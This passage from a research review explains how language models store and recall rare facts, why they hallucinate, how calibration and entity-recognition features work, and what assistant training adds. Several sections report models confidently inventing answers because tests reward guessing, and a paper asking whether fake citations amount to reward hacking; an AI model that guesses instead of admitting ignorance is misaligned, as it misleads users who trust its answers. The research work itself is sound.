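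Facts take up much less space than passages. Learning the capital of Burkina Faso saves about 7.5 bits, and at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold nearly 19 billion facts of that size. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters would be enough for everything in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Yet Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, lacked about a quarter of the Wikipedia facts in Calderon's test, so something besides lack of space must explain why it missed them.

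### Why frequency matters

Most of the facts that models miss are rare. In their survey of research on such facts, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report that these failures persist even though larger models do better on average.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reported an early measurement of the effect. For each quiz question, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The count is rough, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

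Questions about rare facts don't appear to be harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that those documents had made the model more accurate.

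They estimated that a BLOOM model would need about 10¹⁸ weights to match people on rare facts. That forecast now looks far too pessimistic as a guide to what models can learn. Gemini 3 Pro could supply nearly all the facts from even the least visited articles in Calderon's test, and it surely has fewer than 10¹⁸ weights. The tests differ, and the forecast assumed that the training text would stay the same as models grew. More text gives a model more chances to see each rare fact.

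Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how each exposure to a fact affects a model. They continued training partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others ten times at intervals of 100 training steps. After every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to the right words in a test sentence.

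The probability jumped after each appearance and then declined as training continued on other text. The decline was steep at first and then slowed:

share of the gain lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁)

Here a is a constant that sets the speed of forgetting. The model loses as much of the gain between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. If the fact comes up again before the gain is gone, the next gain adds to what is left, and eventually the right answer becomes the most probable one. If the gap is too long, each gain disappears before the next one.

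Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. On their account, a model will never learn a fact that always appears at longer intervals, however long training lasts. They estimated the threshold by extending the fitted line until the gain reached zero, and they warn that it probably varies between facts, so a sharp cut-off is still a hypothesis. They did measure the build-up and decay directly, and both resemble what Eichin's team found for recited passages.

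The wording of the repeats mattered as well. Ten identical copies raised the probability more than ten paraphrases did, but the gain generally faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two gains were about equal. With paraphrases, the model did almost as well on a reworded test sentence as on the original. This may be one reason developers get better models when they remove duplicate documents.

Models also didn't get better at learning facts as training went on. One that had seen 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each appearance of a fact than one that had seen 170 billion. The exception was an early version of the smallest model (a billion weights), which learned erratically. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain amount of training before it can learn facts reliably, and that small models may need more training than large ones.

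### Competition from other text

Whether other text makes a model forget a fact should depend on what that text is. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much junk text. The model's capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. When they put the same special token at the start of every biography, as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", the 20-fold loss shrank to a twofold one, although the model was given no instruction that the token marked useful text. The model had enough weights for the facts in both cases, so the junk must have interfered with learning them.

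This interference affects larger models less, according to *Why Larger Models Learn More* by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026). They trained OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights on ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of two artificial tasks at controlled rates. One task was to learn a hidden ranking of 100 arbitrary tokens from examples that each compared two of them. When examples were rare, only the larger models learned the tasks.

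Huang and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model in which each feature a network could learn has a usefulness:

usefulness = how often the task appears × how much the feature reduces the error on it

A network with room for N features ends up with the N most useful ones. A small network is still improving on common tasks when an example of a rare task appears, so updates from the common tasks soon overwrite what it learned from that example. A large network has already learned the common tasks well, so its loss on them is low and their updates are weak. It therefore retains what it learned from the rare task until the next example of that task.

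The OLMo results fit this account. In the model with 20 million weights, updates from ordinary text often pushed the relevant weights along the direction that mattered for the rare task, but in the model with a billion weights, the updates were almost unrelated to that direction. The researchers also kept the total number of examples the same but gave models 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch. The longer gaps made learning worse.

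These tasks have rules that a model can work out, but an isolated fact has none, so the result may not carry over completely. Chang and colleagues did find something similar with invented facts, where a model with 7 billion weights gained more from each appearance of a fact than one with 1 billion. Song and Ye found that tiny transformers also memorised random labels much faster when they had spare capacity. By their fitted formula, memorising a set of labels takes about 37 passes if the set fills a tenth of a model's capacity and about 3,100 if it fills half. Extra weights therefore seem to help a model learn rare facts even when a smaller model would be far from full.

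### Testing many models on obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li (2026; not the Li who works with Allen-Zhu), tests full-sized models with 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Many ask when a university, bridge or town was founded, and others ask for a little-known computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li chose facts that a model can't work out from other facts, so that better reasoning wouldn't help.

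Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size:

accuracy ≈ constant + 0.159 × log₁₀(number of weights)

Each tenfold increase in model size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Small models could answer most of the easiest questions, and larger ones could also answer questions from progressively harder levels. On the hardest level, the typical score was about 8%, and the best models got 22–28%.

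Some of this pattern comes from how Li built the test. He sorted the questions using six models of increasing size, and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. The remaining questions were bound to favour larger models. Scores on SimpleQA, which other researchers built differently, were nearly as strongly related to size, but Li had them for only ten open models.

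In models divided into blocks, only a few of which run for each token, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number used for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar result in their small models. An ordinary model had only 1.3 times the capacity of one with the same total number of weights that used under 9% of them at a time. Facts therefore seem to be spread across all the blocks.

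More surprisingly, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, models of the same size improved by about two points a month.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, checked the first version of the paper and tried to overturn this result. They adjusted for the developer and the model family, left out thinking models, and removed the open models that Li had used to sort the questions, and the result held in every test.

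Li's estimates of the size of closed models were much worse. Because accuracy rises with size, Li ran the formula backwards to estimate a model's undisclosed size from its score. His first estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion weights. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code had raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate to 1.5 trillion. Li accepted that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

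Refusals add an error that the range doesn't cover. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth level, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. The lower score probably reflects a change in when the model declines to answer, though taken at face value it would imply a model more than 20 times smaller. The test also counts facts as missing when a model has encoded them but can't recall them.

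### Full, or badly filled?

Li argues that larger models store more facts because facts take up space. A founding year takes about nine bits however the model is trained, so storing more facts requires more parameters. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the models are full. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 200 million founding years, far more than there are notable universities, bridges and towns. If models lack some of these years, the likelier reason is that those facts appear too rarely in the training text to be retained alongside everything else in it.

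In that case, the lack of progress since 2023 shows that developers of open models haven't found a way to keep more rare facts in the same number of weights, but not that it can't be done. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with a marker token suggest that some improvement is possible, at least in small models trained on artificial text.

Li's results on which facts models know fit this explanation. For 78 questions about subjects with an English Wikipedia page, the number of page views had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of models that answered correctly. Fame helped more with names than with years. When a subject had articles in at least 16 languages, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right year 47% of the time. For the most obscure subjects, the figures were 30% and 26%. People who write about a famous bridge nearly always name it but seldom mention when it opened. Founding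 years were easier for journals than their fame would suggest and harder for towns, perhaps because a town's founding date appears in little besides histories of the town. Li couldn't count the mentions in the training text, so this explanation remains an inference.

These findings fit the idea of a store of facts better than Chiang's comparison to a blurry picture, because models get common facts almost entirely right and lack many rare ones. Chiang's comparison does fit facts that a model has only partly learned. In Chang's experiments, a single mention of a fact made the right answer slightly more probable, but not enough for the model to give it.

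### Does good prediction require memorising rare cases?

Storing something that occurs once in the training text uses at least as many bits as it saves. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that a model may still have to memorise it to make good predictions about new cases. His argument concerns programs that learn to label examples.

1. The examples belong to many types. A few types are common, and very many are rare.
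2. A large share of the training examples are therefore the only one of their type.
3. The program can't tell whether such an example is a freak that will never recur or the first sign of a type that will.
4. Other types give no clue to its label. If the type does recur, the program can get it right only by having memorised the one example it saw.

Suppose 200,000 of a million training examples are each the only one of their type, and each of those types turns up about once in a million new cases. Together, these types make up about a fifth of new cases. A program that ignores examples whose type appears only once in training will get most of that fifth wrong.

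The conclusion assumes that rare types make up more than a small part of the whole and that common types don't offer good clues to them. Otherwise, the model would lose little by ignoring rare types. The model also needs enough capacity to store the single examples along with everything else.

Arbitrary facts meet these conditions well. Knowing 199 capitals doesn't help with the 200th, and people ask many questions about obscure subjects, though few about any particular one. But remembering the exact words of an article that appeared once helps only if someone repeats them, and a model with 0.017 bits per token can't store every article in case that happens. So the argument gives a good reason to want a model that keeps facts it has rarely seen, but a much weaker reason to want one that keeps their original wording. It also doesn't explain why gradient descent would keep either, since training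 lowers the loss on the text the model is given, regardless of what people will ask later.

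## Does a model know which facts it lacks?

Language models have, to some extent, information about which facts they lack. Their internal signals separate familiar people, films and places from unfamiliar ones, and their probabilities help indicate which answers are likely to be right. But assistants often answer even when they lack the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew the date. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

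### Why a base model answers anyway

Suppose a base model has to continue "Adam Kalai was born on" and has no information about the date. In its training text a date nearly always follows such words, so giving probability to "an unknown day" usually raises the loss. The model does best by spreading its probability over the possible dates. If each day gets 1/365, the loss on the true date is about 8.5 bits.

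Those probabilities represent the model's ignorance quite accurately. But when a program draws one date from them and prints "Adam Kalai was born on 15 June", the reader can't tell whether the model gave that date a probability of 99% or 0.3%.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability should be right. Next-token training pushes a model towards calibration. If its 70% answers were right only half the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, and gradient descent can usually find such a simple change. But a model can be calibrated without knowing the facts. If it gives every date a 1/365 chance of being a person's birthday, it is well calibrated but can't tell you when the birthday is.

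### The singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model must make a certain share of errors even if its training text contains none. They start by using the model as a judge of statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. They test it on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and show that

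share of errors when writing ≥ 2 × share of errors when judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. For birthdays it is tiny compared with E, since each person has 364 wrong dates. δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often such statements occur in real text. A judge with no information about someone's birthday does no better than a coin toss, so it is wrong about half the time. Doubling that gives an error rate near 100% when the model writes birthdays for such people.

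The remaining problem is to estimate how often the model will meet a fact that was missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate:

singleton rate = facts that appear exactly once in the training examples / all training examples, counting repeats

This draws on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if a fifth of the birthday statements in a collection concern people whose birthdays appear only once, about a fifth of further statements will concern people whose birthdays don't appear at all. The unavoidable errors are about these absent people, so the model would still make them even if it had memorised every birthday that appears only once.

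For arbitrary facts, the full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. Take 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them singletons:

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln 100,000,000)/10,000 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

A well-calibrated base model would therefore give a false date at least 18% of the time. With a million statements and the same share of singletons, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%, so the usual shorthand "20% singletons, at least 20% errors" is safe only for large collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as roughly the singleton rate, so the bound can't be made much stronger.

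A model can escape the bound by being badly calibrated. One that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because its training text is full of dates. Adding to the training text examples of people admitting ignorance doesn't remove the problem, since a calibrated model still has to give dates about as often as the text does. The proof doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and decline everything else.

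Real base models should do worse than the bound on facts like these, because a single mention is seldom enough for a model to learn a fact, as Chang found in experiments. They may do better where facts aren't arbitrary and a name gives a clue. The theory also fits some hallucinations poorly. Models have often invented academic references, yet most publications appear several times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers, so the singleton rate should be low. In the journal version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database does.

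### Why assistants keep guessing

Assistant training could teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests work against this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular tests they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four other widely used tests. On those with four options per question, a model with no knowledge gets 25% on average by guessing.

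Counting wrong answers separately from declined questions can change how models rank. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, but it answers more than three quarters of the questions wrongly. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state how the test will mark errors. To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. With a chance p of being right, the average score for answering is then

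p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 75% means a penalty of three points. The net score on AA-Omniscience has a penalty of one point, so it rewards guessing whenever the model is more likely right than wrong.

They tested the incentives on four models with a simple check against hallucination. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The table shows results when the prompt doesn't mention how answers are marked.

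| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Net score | Net score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

The check lowered accuracy and raised net score for every model, so a developer who cares about accuracy rankings has a reason to leave it out. When the prompt stated the penalty for errors, the check raised the score at every penalty tested. It also raised accuracy slightly when errors carried no penalty, but there it selected the better of the two answers instead of declining, so that result isn't evidence about abstention.

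Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, even though the prompt warned them that errors would be heavily penalised. Each would have done better by declining every question. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough to avoid a negative score.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that this argument doesn't measure how much hallucination comes from incentives and how much from missing knowledge. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply differs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accepts that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. Tests affect them through developers, who choose training methods and models partly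 by test scores. The experiment with the check shows that accuracy rankings discourage a useful remedy, but it doesn't show that any company has dropped one for that reason.

Kalai and colleagues argue that greater accuracy alone will not eliminate hallucination, because some questions will always be unanswerable, such as when someone's birthday is if they have never made it public. They concede that putting scoring rules in a prompt is artificial, since users seldom say how sure they want an assistant to be.

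Penalties can also fail when developers use them in training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) accepts that they work for a perfectly rational test-taker, but examines a model that learns by small adjustments. If the model answers with probability a and otherwise declines, the training signal on that choice is proportional to a(1 − a). At a = 0.5 the factor is 0.25, and at a = 0.01 it is about 25 times smaller. A model that has learned to decline nearly everything therefore gets hardly any signal to start answering again. According to the paper, the usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the base model, can fail too.

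The problem seems manageable with modest rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models some credit for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without badly damaging performance, especially in larger models. Some of its main experiments used mathematics problems, so the trade-off could differ for factual questions.

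### Signals in the probabilities

None of this would help much if models had no information about their own chances of being right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights, mostly without assistant training, in an early study called *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration noticeably worse.

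The researchers also had models propose answers to open questions and then estimate the probability that a particular answer was true. These estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and improved when the prompt included several of the model's other attempts. Including them resembles the later method of checking whether a model's repeated answers agree, since a model that lacks a fact tends to give a different answer each time.

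In a third experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Models trained on trivia questions could also distinguish the mathematics and coding problems they could solve from those they couldn't, although their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Such models might have learned only which questions are hard for everyone, so the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's. The advantage was small, which suggests that much of what the models had learned was how hard questions are in general.

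Assistant training can distort these probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showing that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and clearly less so after reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem in Anthropic's assistants, but largely corrected it by dividing all the scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. That adjustment can't add information about any particular question, so the assistants must have kept much of the base model's signal in an exaggerated form.

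How well a model is calibrated, meaning how closely its confidence matches its accuracy, depends on how it was trained. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups a model's sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and checks whether an answer that makes up 80% of the samples is right about 80% of the time. Base models did well on this test, even those with a billion weights or fewer. For Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example conversations were better calibrated than a version further trained on people's preferences between answers. The first two were trained with next-token loss, which penalises a model for misjudging probabilities, while the preference method has no such penalty. Thinking before answering can also disrupt calibration, because the model may not have determined how likely each answer is until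 it has worked through the problem.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses base models to correct the confidence of assistants. Using a Google base model with 12 billion weights reduced GPT-4o's calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right, from 21.2% to 7.0%. A small model from another company can't contain a record of what GPT-4o has learned, so GPT-4o's confidence probably needed a general correction more than new information about each question.

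### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Calibration describes a model's output, but *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked inside the network for a signal that a model lacks information about someone or something. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 base models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

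They then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that approximate a model's running vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the vector, each d is a direction, each a is how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant. Most of the a's are zero for any given vector. For each direction, the researchers compared how often it was active at the end of known names and at the end of unknown ones.

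A few directions separated known names from unknown ones well across all four kinds of name, most clearly in the middle layers. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*. The direction for unknown names was active more often on songs released after the models' training cutoff, as expected if it responds to unfamiliarity.

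The researchers tested whether these directions affect behaviour by asking the assistant version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names of each kind. It declined to answer some of them. Adding more of the unknown-name direction to the running vector made it decline nearly all of them, and could also make it refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. When the researchers strengthened the known-name direction instead, the model made up details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to answer a question about.

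The directions also affect how the model looks up facts. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that collect attributes from the end of a name attend less to unknown names, and that adding the unknown-name direction reduces their attention even to known names. A missing fact can therefore leave a signal that later layers use, so recall and invention are not quite the same process, contrary to what Chiang's and Bender's accounts would suggest.

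### Declining by default

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the assistant declines to answer by default. A group of features, which are directions like those in Ferrando's work, pushes the model to reply that it can't answer. The user-assistant conversation format is enough to activate these features, and an unfamiliar name activates them further. Features for familiar people and topics switch them off, which lets the model answer.

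The researchers compared Michael Jordan with an unknown name, Michael Batkin. Without the conversation format, the model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball", as we would expect of a base model. As an assistant, it replied with an apology that it had no definite record of him. Artificially activating the features for familiar names stopped the apology and made the model name a sport more or less at random. Weakening those features in the question about Jordan sometimes produced an uncertain reply, although the model could answer the question.

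This arrangement fails when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. His name had partly activated the features for familiar people, which suppressed the default refusal, so the model made a plausible guess. It declined to answer when the researchers weakened those features enough, as it had when asked the same question about a less famous researcher. The signal indicates whether a name is familiar, which is often but not always a good guide to whether the model has a particular fact about that person.

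The explanation is incomplete even for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the successful changes had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Ferrando's team also made large changes, typically adding a direction about twice as long as the running vector. They found the same pattern, with weaker effects, in a Gemma model with nine billion weights and in Llama 3.1 8B. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, extends the Gemma result beyond English. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the steering works on this wrong answer too. This fits a signal for familiarity better than one for truth.

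All these models date from 2024, and the experiments cover only a few kinds of question. Later assistants probably have something similar, since developers still train them to decline questions about unfamiliar things, but the details may differ.

### Detecting invented names and dates

Testing whether a model recognises a name before it starts answering can't catch every invention in a long reply that mixes correct and made-up details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors to read a model's running vector at each token as it writes. The simplest detector is a linear map, like the one Gurnee and Tegmark used for places, followed by a step that turns the result into a probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date or citation.

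On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, this simple detector scored 0.87, and a more elaborate one scored 0.90. The score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen invented item above a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. A method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary scored 0.71. The simple detector also needs much less computation than sampling, because it uses vectors that the model computes anyway.

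Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had labelled the training examples by searching the web. A person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 84% of them. It labelled an item as invented when it couldn't find enough evidence either way, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise obscure items. Detectors trained on one model also worked on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors capture general patterns of hallucination. If so, they don't simply detect what one particular model knows.

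These signals are weaker when a model has the relevant facts but fails to use them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models the names of two similar scientists and a description that fitted both except for one fact, which ruled out one of them. With low thinking effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of 2,925 questions. In 61% of those errors, it correctly answered both separate questions about the decisive fact. GPT-5.2 with high effort was wrong 10.3% of the time, and answered both separate questions correctly in just over half of those errors. Errors almost disappeared when the prompt included the scientists' profiles.

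Some correct answers to the separate questions may have been luck, but the pattern resembles Calderon's cases of facts that are encoded but not recalled. Hu and colleagues also tried six detectors on the same kind of errors in Llama 3.1 8B. Without access to the profiles, the detectors scored between 0.53 and 0.66, not far above guessing. A model that often declines to answer when a name is unfamiliar has no particular reason to decline here, because both scientists may be familiar to it.

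### From a signal to an answer

Assistant training seems to reuse the base model's signal for familiar names, as Ferrando and colleagues suggest. They found the directions for this signal with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma and ordinary text, and the same directions controlled refusals in the assistant. Next-token prediction favours the development of such a signal in a base model, because the loss is lower when the model makes confident predictions about familiar people and spreads the probability more widely for everyone else.

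Next-token prediction does not generally train the base model to turn that signal into "I don't know". Gemma 2's developers had to include examples that encouraged the assistant to decline to answer, which they say improved its factual accuracy. Assistant training also has to set how sure a model should be before it answers. The right level depends on how much errors would harm the user, and ordinary text cannot determine it. But assistant training can also make a model less reliable, because training on preferences can damage calibration and training on unfamiliar facts can eventually increase hallucination.

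It is harder to make refusals depend on the particular fact. Claude could recognise Karpathy without being able to name one of his papers, so more training to decline unfamiliar names wouldn't have prevented that mistake. Checking a proposed answer is more promising, because a second attempt may produce a different paper. In the 2026 experiment, such a check raised GPT-5's net score by 23 points with no change to its weights, so GPT-5 already had useful information about its errors that it wasn't using when it answered.

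## Does assistant training add knowledge or give access to it?

Assistant training mostly gives access to knowledge the base model already has. Developers can also teach a model new facts at this stage, but the model learns them slowly and, without special precautions, gets worse at recalling some of the facts it already knew. The best-known evidence in this dispute is about style and reasoning. The experiments that test facts directly are newer, and most of them support the view that assistant training gives access to existing knowledge.

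### Assistants made with very little

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues turned base models into rudimentary assistants with a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen sample conversations. The prompt changed no weights, so any fact the models gave that wasn't in the prompt had to come from next-token training. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, as if playing a character from their training text. The prompt made small models worse at tasks such as coding but hardly affected large ones. The researchers expected prompting to have limits, such as that a prompted model might sound like an honest assistant while falsely implying that it can book a flight.

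In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a Llama model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Crowd workers then compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of cases and judged LIMA's equal or better in the other 43%. Against Google's Bard, LIMA's answer was equal or better in 58%. LIMA also did better than Alpaca, which had the same base model and 52,000 training examples. A thousand examples can contain only a small part of what 300 varied prompts call for, so most of the content must have come from the base model. However, the crowd workers were choosing the answer they preferred, so their judgments don't test whether LIMA's facts are right.

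In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had an assistant write answers, then checked how its base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. Across 1,000 answers, 77.7% of the assistant's tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its top three. Most of the large differences involved words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". In one answer about dogs, the key word "Chihuahua" was also the base model's first choice.

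This count treats all tokens alike, although a single token can decide whether an answer is right. In a 200-token answer, the 7.8% outside the top three would be about 16 tokens, which could include every name and date in it. For each prediction, the base model was also given the assistant's answer up to that point. To remove this help, Lin and colleagues had base models write whole answers themselves, with general instructions and three sample conversations in the prompt. On their tests, the prompted versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat the assistants that developers had trained from them. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) likewise reports that a base model's answers came close to an assistant's when the prompt included examples of the assistant's answers.

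All these assistants date from 2023 or earlier, when assistant training was much lighter than it is now. The experiments show that a base model can supply the content of ordinary helpful answers. They are weaker evidence about mathematics or hard factual questions, where later work found larger gaps.

### Skills that keep improving

Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples of one task at a time, such as mathematics or coding, and fitted a curve to the results:

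accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

D is the number of examples, and b is a constant for a given model and task. Each doubling of D therefore multiplies accuracy by the same factor. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as long as the researchers added data.

They also tested the kind of evidence LIMA used, preference votes. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first solved 14.7% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged pairs of answers, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84% of the time. A model can evidently win preference votes with a pleasant style even when most of its answers are wrong, which weakens the 43% figure as evidence about ability.

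Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the superficial part. They took Llama 2 base models and retrained only the output layer, which turns the last running vector into scores for the vocabulary, to imitate the chat versions:

scores = (W + ΔW) h

Training could adjust ΔW, but the vector h still came from the unchanged base model. The change could therefore make some tokens more likely in general, without altering how the model combined information from the text. Adjusting ΔW reproduced all of the chat models' gains in safety, 58% of their gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers.

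In one problem, a customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The model with the new output layer laid out the steps as neatly as the chat model did, but gave the total as $894 instead of $694. The chat model had changed the base model's first digit from 8 to 6, a change to one token among dozens by Lin's count.

The remaining gap shows that assistant training also changes how the inner layers process text. It doesn't show that training added facts, because a model may need different processing to use a fact it already has.

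### How short a program is enough

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested their measure, which is the length of the shortest program that brings a base model to a given score on a task. They wrote Python programs that adapt a base model and counted the bits in each, including any data it contained. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained a small set of extra weights, and others contained examples on which they first trained the model. A language model can compress any text, so the researchers used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples.

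The three base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school mathematics problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. The best score found for SmolLM3, a smaller model, was 58.4%, which took a program of about six gigabytes.

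This largely reconciles the two sides. Zhou and colleagues were right that a little information can bring out much of what a base model can do, and Raghavendra and colleagues were right that the last part of the improvement can take far more. Assistant training shortens the program needed. After SmolLM3's developers trained it as an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely raised its score, which reached 82.8%. That score is well above the base model's best, so assistant training did more than shorten the program needed. Part of the improvement may come from the assistant's training data, which included the practice problems that go with the test.

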